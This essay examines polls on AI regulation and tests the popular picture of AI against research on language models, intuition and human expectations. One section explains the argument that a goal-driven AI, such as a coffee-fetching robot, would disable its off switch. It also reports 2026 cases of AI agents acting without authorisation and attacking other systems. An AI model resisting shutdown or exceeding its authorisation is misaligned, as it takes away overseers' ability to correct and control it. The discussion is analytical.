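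But a belief that nearly everyone shares could be the reason support is so high. If 95 percent of people thought that AI has no conscience, and wanted safety standards for that reason, a survey would show almost no correlation between the belief and support, because it would include hardly anyone without the belief for comparison. Researchers would have to change people's belief to measure its effect on support.

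Real polls show a similar pattern with optimism about AI. In the Navigator Research survey, 26 percent of frequent AI users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58 percent of people who rarely or never use it. Yet 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation, only 4 points fewer than among all respondents. Among people who said they love AI, 57 percent wanted more regulation.

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a much larger gap, but between two small groups. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that among the 22 percent of respondents who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country, 83 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Among the 7 percent who expected a very positive effect, 43 percent thought so. Overall, 65 percent of respondents held this view, and without the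 most pessimistic group the figure would still be about 60 percent.

### Standards, slowdowns and bans

People are more divided over stricter proposals, so their beliefs about AI could affect support for those proposals more. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards. When offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Most people who want standards therefore don't want development to stop, even temporarily. CBS News also concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

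The 30 percent who chose a stop is less than half of the 63 percent who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the AIMS survey. The two results are three years apart and concern different proposals. The AIMS question also offered no milder alternative, so someone who would have preferred strict testing could only agree or disagree with a ban.

People can want these measures for opposite reasons. One person might support safety audits so that hospitals can use AI sooner, and oppose a ban for the same reason. Another might dismiss audits as a way of letting companies carry on. Combining answers about audits, slowdowns and bans into a single score for "support for regulation" would therefore be a mistake.

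The Corion experiments measured support only for bans. Learning that an AI sets its own goals might make people want it tested before release, even if it doesn't make them want to ban the whole technology.

People also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Navigator Research survey, which let people choose up to three options, 48 percent trusted independent experts to regulate AI, 33 percent a new federal agency, 21 percent an international organisation and 21 percent AI companies. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 split almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress.

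### Do people just distrust the companies?

Distrust of AI companies is widespread enough to explain much of the support for oversight. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. People who think a company will cut corners have reason to want someone else to check its products, whatever they think of AI's mind.

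But distrust can't be the only reason. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24 percent of respondents had at least some trust in the leaders and 86 percent supported independent standards. These add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of respondents were in both groups. That is over two-fifths of those who had some trust in the leaders, and the actual share is probably much higher.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation across the seven countries they studied. Their analysis may underestimate the effect of distrust because it compared people who saw the same level of risk in AI. If people think AI is risky partly because they distrust its makers, that comparison removes some of the effect.

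### Jobs

About as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that his greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that he also brought up *The Terminator*. He would presumably count as a supporter of human control in a poll, but his answer wouldn't show whether he was thinking of self-driving trucks or *The Terminator*.

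Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference in support between occupations, although we would expect one if fear for one's own job drove support. They suggest that people in all kinds of work share this fear. People may also want to protect other workers, such as their children. The result is therefore stronger evidence against simple self-interest than against concern about jobs in general.

### Party and competition with China

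In the United States, Democrats and Republicans differ more on some questions about AI than on others. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. But the parties were only 6 points apart in the May Fox News poll, where 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

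The president is a Republican who opposes slowing AI down, so saying that the government does too little is partly a criticism of him. That probably explains some of the 26-point gap. But Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, and a majority of both wanted more regulation in the Navigator Research survey. Party can therefore help explain how strongly people criticise current policy, but not why most people in both parties want rules.

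Competition with China mostly explains why some people oppose restrictions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought it more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 percent thought the opposite. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, which named China, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development and about two in ten preferred a race. Competition may also influence the kind of oversight people want. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in most of the countries they surveyed preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference.

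### Did the news create the support?

The autumn polls followed a summer in which AI agents were reported to have attacked other companies' systems and AI executives publicly called for a slowdown. Sixty-nine percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about those calls. Some may have found it easier to support a slowdown once AI executives were asking for one.

But most of the support predated the incidents. Seventy-one percent backed government regulation to slow AI in the 2023 AIMS survey, and the voters Fox News polled favoured caution months before the incidents. General opinions of AI also changed little in 2026. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who saw AI as having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to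 39 percent in September, a change within the margin of error.

The news seems to have changed how much people care about AI more than what they want done about it. According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60 to 66 percent between December 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the share who named AI among the five most important issues for the president and Congress tripled, from 7 to 21 percent. Even then, far more people (61 percent) named the cost of living.

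## How accurate is the picture?

Each of the four claims in the picture needs a separate check, and its accuracy can depend on which AI it is applied to. Chatbots are the best test, because they are what Americans most often think of when they hear "AI". They run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text.

### Is AI better than people at mental work?

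AI is better than people at many tasks and worse at others, and it is hard to guess which. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) compared people and AI on quiz questions. On 45 percent of the questions, AI's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than people's. Another 18 percent were hard for both, with accuracy below 40 percent. On the remaining 37 percent, people either did clearly better than AI or scored fairly close to it.

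Researchers call this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that can summarise vast amounts of text and speak dozens of languages but fail to count the letters in a common word. Developers tend to fix particular failures like this one, so any list of them soon goes out of date. A pocket calculator's abilities are also uneven, but its users know that it can only do arithmetic.

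### How a language model writes an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It splits the text so far into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens before it, producing a probability for every token that could come next. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

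He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer economic questions immediately with a number, and recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. These probabilities added up to 99.6 percent on average. The model therefore had a range of possible answers to each question, some more likely than others, rather than one stored answer.

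Developers train a language model instead of writing rules for what it says. During training, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make the right token a little more probable. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

A language model's processing is more like quick recognition than following explicit rules. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, Gigerenzer points out that a native speaker immediately senses something wrong with "I could not agree to you" but may not be able to name the rule. A language model has also learned from examples that "with" is much more likely than "to" in that sentence, and no line of its program contains the rule. The model's arithmetic follows strict rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for grammar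 or medicine.

Some people rate AI as driven almost entirely by reason. That description fits chatbots less well than it fits expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied rules people had written.

Newer "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer, make the popular picture more accurate. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct final answers, for example in mathematics, and the models learn to split up problems, try different approaches and correct mistakes. This resembles deliberation, although the models still produce each token of the working in the same way as earlier models. The working is also an unreliable guide to what determined the answer.

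People also combine intuition and analysis. Gigerenzer cites interviews in which most of the Nobel laureates interviewed said their big leap came from switching between the two. A reasoning model does something loosely similar when it produces a quick suggestion and then checks it.

### Does quick recognition count as intuition?

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found AI research, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. This process doesn't require a living brain, so a machine that has learned enough patterns could have intuition in Simon's sense.

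Gigerenzer's account bases intuition on long practice, and it also allows for something similar in machines. He adds that good intuitions depend on feedback and apply only in the area where a person learned them. In its basic training, a language model gets feedback on which words come next, so its best intuitions should be about what people usually write, which is not always true.

But he also calls intuition a feeling, so on a strict reading a machine that isn't conscious could have the recognition without the intuition.

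Bas and Dörfler (2024), in *Can AI have intuition?*, conclude that AI currently cannot have it. They list six features of intuition and argue that AI lacks all of them:

- Intuition skips steps, while AI carries out every step very quickly.
- Intuition works independently of logic, while AI depends on logic or on statistics that conform to it.
- People can't explain how an intuition arose, while someone with enough time could trace how an AI reached its answer.
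- Intuition takes in the big picture, while AI adds up details.
- Intuition comes with a sense of certainty, while AI can neither doubt nor be certain.
- Intuition arrives spontaneously, while AI needs a command.

Several of these arguments compare what a person is aware of with what happens inside a machine. A chess master is not aware of any steps when she sees a good move, but her brain cells carry out many. If a neuroscientist traced them all, nobody would conclude that she had no intuition. Even tracing every multiplication in a language model would not explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

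The argument about spontaneity has a different weakness. Bas and Dörfler accept that people can deliberately set off an intuition, so needing a user's prompt doesn't by itself rule out intuition in an AI.

Their point about certainty is stronger. A model can assign an answer a 99 percent probability without feeling sure of it, and many people mean a feeling when they talk about a hunch. But then the argument depends on whether AI can feel, which is a separate question.

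People who say that AI lacks intuition may be right if they mean a gut feeling, but they are probably wrong if they mean an expert's quick recognition. A machine could make good or bad judgements with or without either kind of intuition. Bas and Dörfler recommend using AI to find patterns in large amounts of data but leaving people to judge which patterns matter. Someone could accept that advice without accepting their definition of intuition.

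### Can a machine without instincts be dangerous?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved as social animals that competed for survival and status. AI did not evolve this way, so it has no survival instinct or urge to rule unless someone builds one in. Zador and LeCun therefore saw no reason to fear that intelligence alone would lead machines to take over, though they accepted that AI brings other risks, such as its use in weapons.

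Steve Omohundro had already given a reason for doubt in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay running, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. He said it has similar reasons to acquire resources and to prevent changes to its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot that fetches coffee.

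Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance someone will switch the robot off on its way to the coffee machine. If it leaves the switch alone, it can succeed at most 90 percent of the time. If it can disable the switch without making delivery harder, it can succeed nearly every time. A robot designed only to maximise its chance of delivering coffee would disable the switch, even though it does not fear being switched off.

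The argument works only if the system can plan ahead, knows about the off switch and can interfere with it. Its goal must also give it no reason to leave the switch alone. LeCun has replied that designers can build in safeguards. Russell suggests making a system uncertain about what people want, so that a person reaching for the switch gives it a reason to stop.

AI probably has no evolved instincts, as Zador and LeCun argue, but that alone doesn't make it safe. Omohundro and Russell show how a machine could resist people without any instinct, although we can't tell from their argument alone whether present systems would. Language models may also imitate a wish to survive, because they learn from human writing, where nearly everyone wants to live.

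In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, did things their operators had not authorised. These cases do not show that the agents wanted power or survival, since a system without any drives could act the same way by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly or misjudging its limits.

People who believe that AI wants nothing may therefore be right about instinct and still be wrong to feel safe.

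### Does AI feel anything?

Nobody knows for certain whether AI feels anything. Scientists have no agreed test for feeling in machines. Some theories link consciousness to having a living body, and others link it to how a system processes information, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot.

A chatbot's own statements can't settle whether it has feelings, because it learned from the writing of people who do, and its developers can train it to claim or deny feelings. People who are sure that AI feels nothing are therefore claiming more than researchers can establish, though nobody has shown that they are wrong.

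### What people think happens inside a chatbot

Most Americans know what chatbots do but not how they do it. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Eighty-six percent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. The table shows how people thought chatbots work.

| Question | Answer | Share |
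|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when someone asks a question? | Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | Guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
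| | Passes the question to a person, who writes the answer | 6% |

About two-thirds of people believed that a chatbot's answer already existed in a database or a script. This belief fits the popular picture well, because a machine that only looks things up would not need intuition. It is partly right, since some chatbots search the web or a set of documents before they answer. Even then, the model usually composes the wording itself.

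Using chatbots does not seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the answer about guessing words and 44 percent chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. Only 51 percent of all respondents knew that AI "hallucinates" when it makes things up, while 21 percent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

*How do people think AI works?* warns that people who think chatbots look up their answers in a database may trust them too much. This is plausible, since a database should not invent a court case or a medical study, but the analysis doesn't compare how much people with and without this belief trusted the answers.

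### Judging AI by what people find difficult

People also predict what AI can do from what they know about human ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) compared people with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot, on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

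The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for humans, people expected a random human's chance of success to be 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's to be 3.2 points lower. They evidently knew that ChatGPT differed from a person, but still assumed that a problem's difficulty for humans affected ChatGPT about half as much. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

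In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly assigned problems to a human or an AI and saw whether each one was solved. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

After 60 rounds, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 34 percent assigned it all 20 problems and 55 percent chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", only 15 percent assigned it all the problems and 73 percent chose the best policy. Giving everything to the AI would produce slightly fewer correct answers than the best policy, about 13.2 out of 20 compared with 14.4. But the result suggests that a less human picture of AI can help people use it well.

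Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real but useless answers. Some answers were understandable mistakes, such as telling a parent where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. The two kinds of answer had scored as equally useless in separate ratings.

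Trust fell 75 percent more after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. Of the people who saw the strange mistakes, 39 percent chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the understandable ones. Only 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second went on to use Dewey, or about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence about actual use is limited.

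The researchers see this as a serious error, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful despite its odd mistakes. But two equally useless answers can differ in how well they predict what the chatbot will do next. A parent who sees an answer about baby food might reasonably suspect that Dewey often misreads questions.

### How people generalise from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of questions, drawn from 79 tasks that ranged from law and physics to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another one, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They tended to change it more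 after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

The researchers used these judgements to train a small language model to estimate what people would expect, then compared its estimates with the actual answers of eight larger models. They scored the match on each question as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is people's estimated confidence from 0 to 1, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and α is how much more an error matters than a correct answer. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. A person for whom errors matter 99 times as much (α = 99) should use the model only when at least 99 percent sure that it is right.

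GPT-4, the most capable model tested, matched expectations best (0.569) when errors mattered no more than correct answers, but worst (0.379) when errors mattered 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that capable models can give people false confidence. For example, people who saw a model answer a question about economics correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

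However, GPT-4's disadvantage was very small. The best score in the high-stakes case was 0.392, from a far weaker model. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, and both scores imply that people would be a little over 60 percent confident on those. People therefore seem overconfident about all the models' mistakes, not just GPT-4's. The models are also old now, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

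An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this. They also overestimated AI's performance relative to their own.

### Do mistakes on easy tasks put people off?

A 2026 follow-up found little sign that people mark AI down more for failing easy tasks than hard ones. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

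People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones.

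The two results may be compatible. The errors in this study fell in an obvious place, so people could learn where the tool was weak. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine that fails in inhuman ways if they can predict when it will fail, as they can with a calculator.

The bids were also surprisingly low. Someone who expects the tool to succeed nine times out of ten should be willing to pay up to 45 cents for a chance at 50 cents. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as much as the AI's.

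### Do people expect AI to choose as they would?

The studies so far were about whether AI gives correct answers. He et al. tested whether people can predict what AI will choose when there may be no correct answer. In January 2025, 300 Americans made decisions about small amounts of money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The table shows five of the decisions.

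| Decision | People's own choice | Their prediction for AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Points bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Points bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

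In every problem, people's average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. On a scale where 0 is the average human choice and 1 is GPT-4o's, these averages fell between 0.08 and 0.20.

GPT-4o was in some ways closer to the popular picture than people expected. It bet little when the odds were only slightly favourable and much more when they were good. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by not cooperating whatever the other does, it rarely cooperated. But it gave a stranger nearly half its points, which would be surprising from a cold calculator. The researchers made it answer without reasoning first, so a reasoning model might choose differently.

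People may say that AI decides by reason and still predict that it will choose much as humans do. Participants also expected its choices to resemble their own. Someone who bet 10 points more than average in the first bet expected the AI to bet about 3.7 points more. In a separate study, people projected their own choices onto other humans to a similar extent. He et al. found no evidence that people who had used AI more made better predictions.

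Such mistakes matter when people let AI act for them, and improving the AI can even leave them worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's loss is the square of the error in a decision, and that guessing gives an average loss of 1. An AI is off by 2.1, but the person thinks it is off by half that. They expect a loss of about 1.10 (1.05²) from using it, so they guess instead. Developers then reduce the AI's error to 1.9. The person now expects a loss of about 0.90 (0.95²), so they hand over the decision and actually lose 3.61 (1.9²). They are worse off because they started using the AI before it was better than guessing.

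### How do experts' expectations differ?

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but the two groups agree more than their average ratings suggest. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, who each rated 15 of 71 things AI might do or cause within ten years. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

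| Rating | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall view | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public and the experts tended to consider the same developments likely (a correlation of 0.73) and to welcome or dislike the same ones (0.86). But the public thought it much more likely that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. Experts were more likely to expect AI to improve health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous.

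Brauner and colleagues also report that benefits influenced the public's overall view about twice as much as risks did, and experts' views about three times as much. Those figures come from comparing people who rated AI as more or less risky in general. When the researchers instead compared the 71 developments with one another, risk influenced both groups' views about equally, so it is not clear that experts care less about risk than the public does.

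Experts' answers are not a reliable measure of the truth either. People who build AI may be too hopeful about it, and nobody can yet check most predictions about the next decade. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026, but the answers date from early 2023 (Petrova, 2026, *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*). Experts who thought then that a loss of control was unlikely had not seen the AI agents of 2026.

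Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* reports on a Pew Research Center study of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Fifty-one percent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. But similar shares of both groups, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the experts, worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

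So people can support regulation without sharing the public's fears. Communications of the ACM also describes a survey in which AI researchers tended to blame public distrust on people knowing too little about AI. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies public attitudes to AI in Britain, disagrees, saying people can understand what AI might mean for society without knowing the technical details. For example, a patient can want someone held responsible for a wrong diagnosis without knowing how a language model picks its next word.
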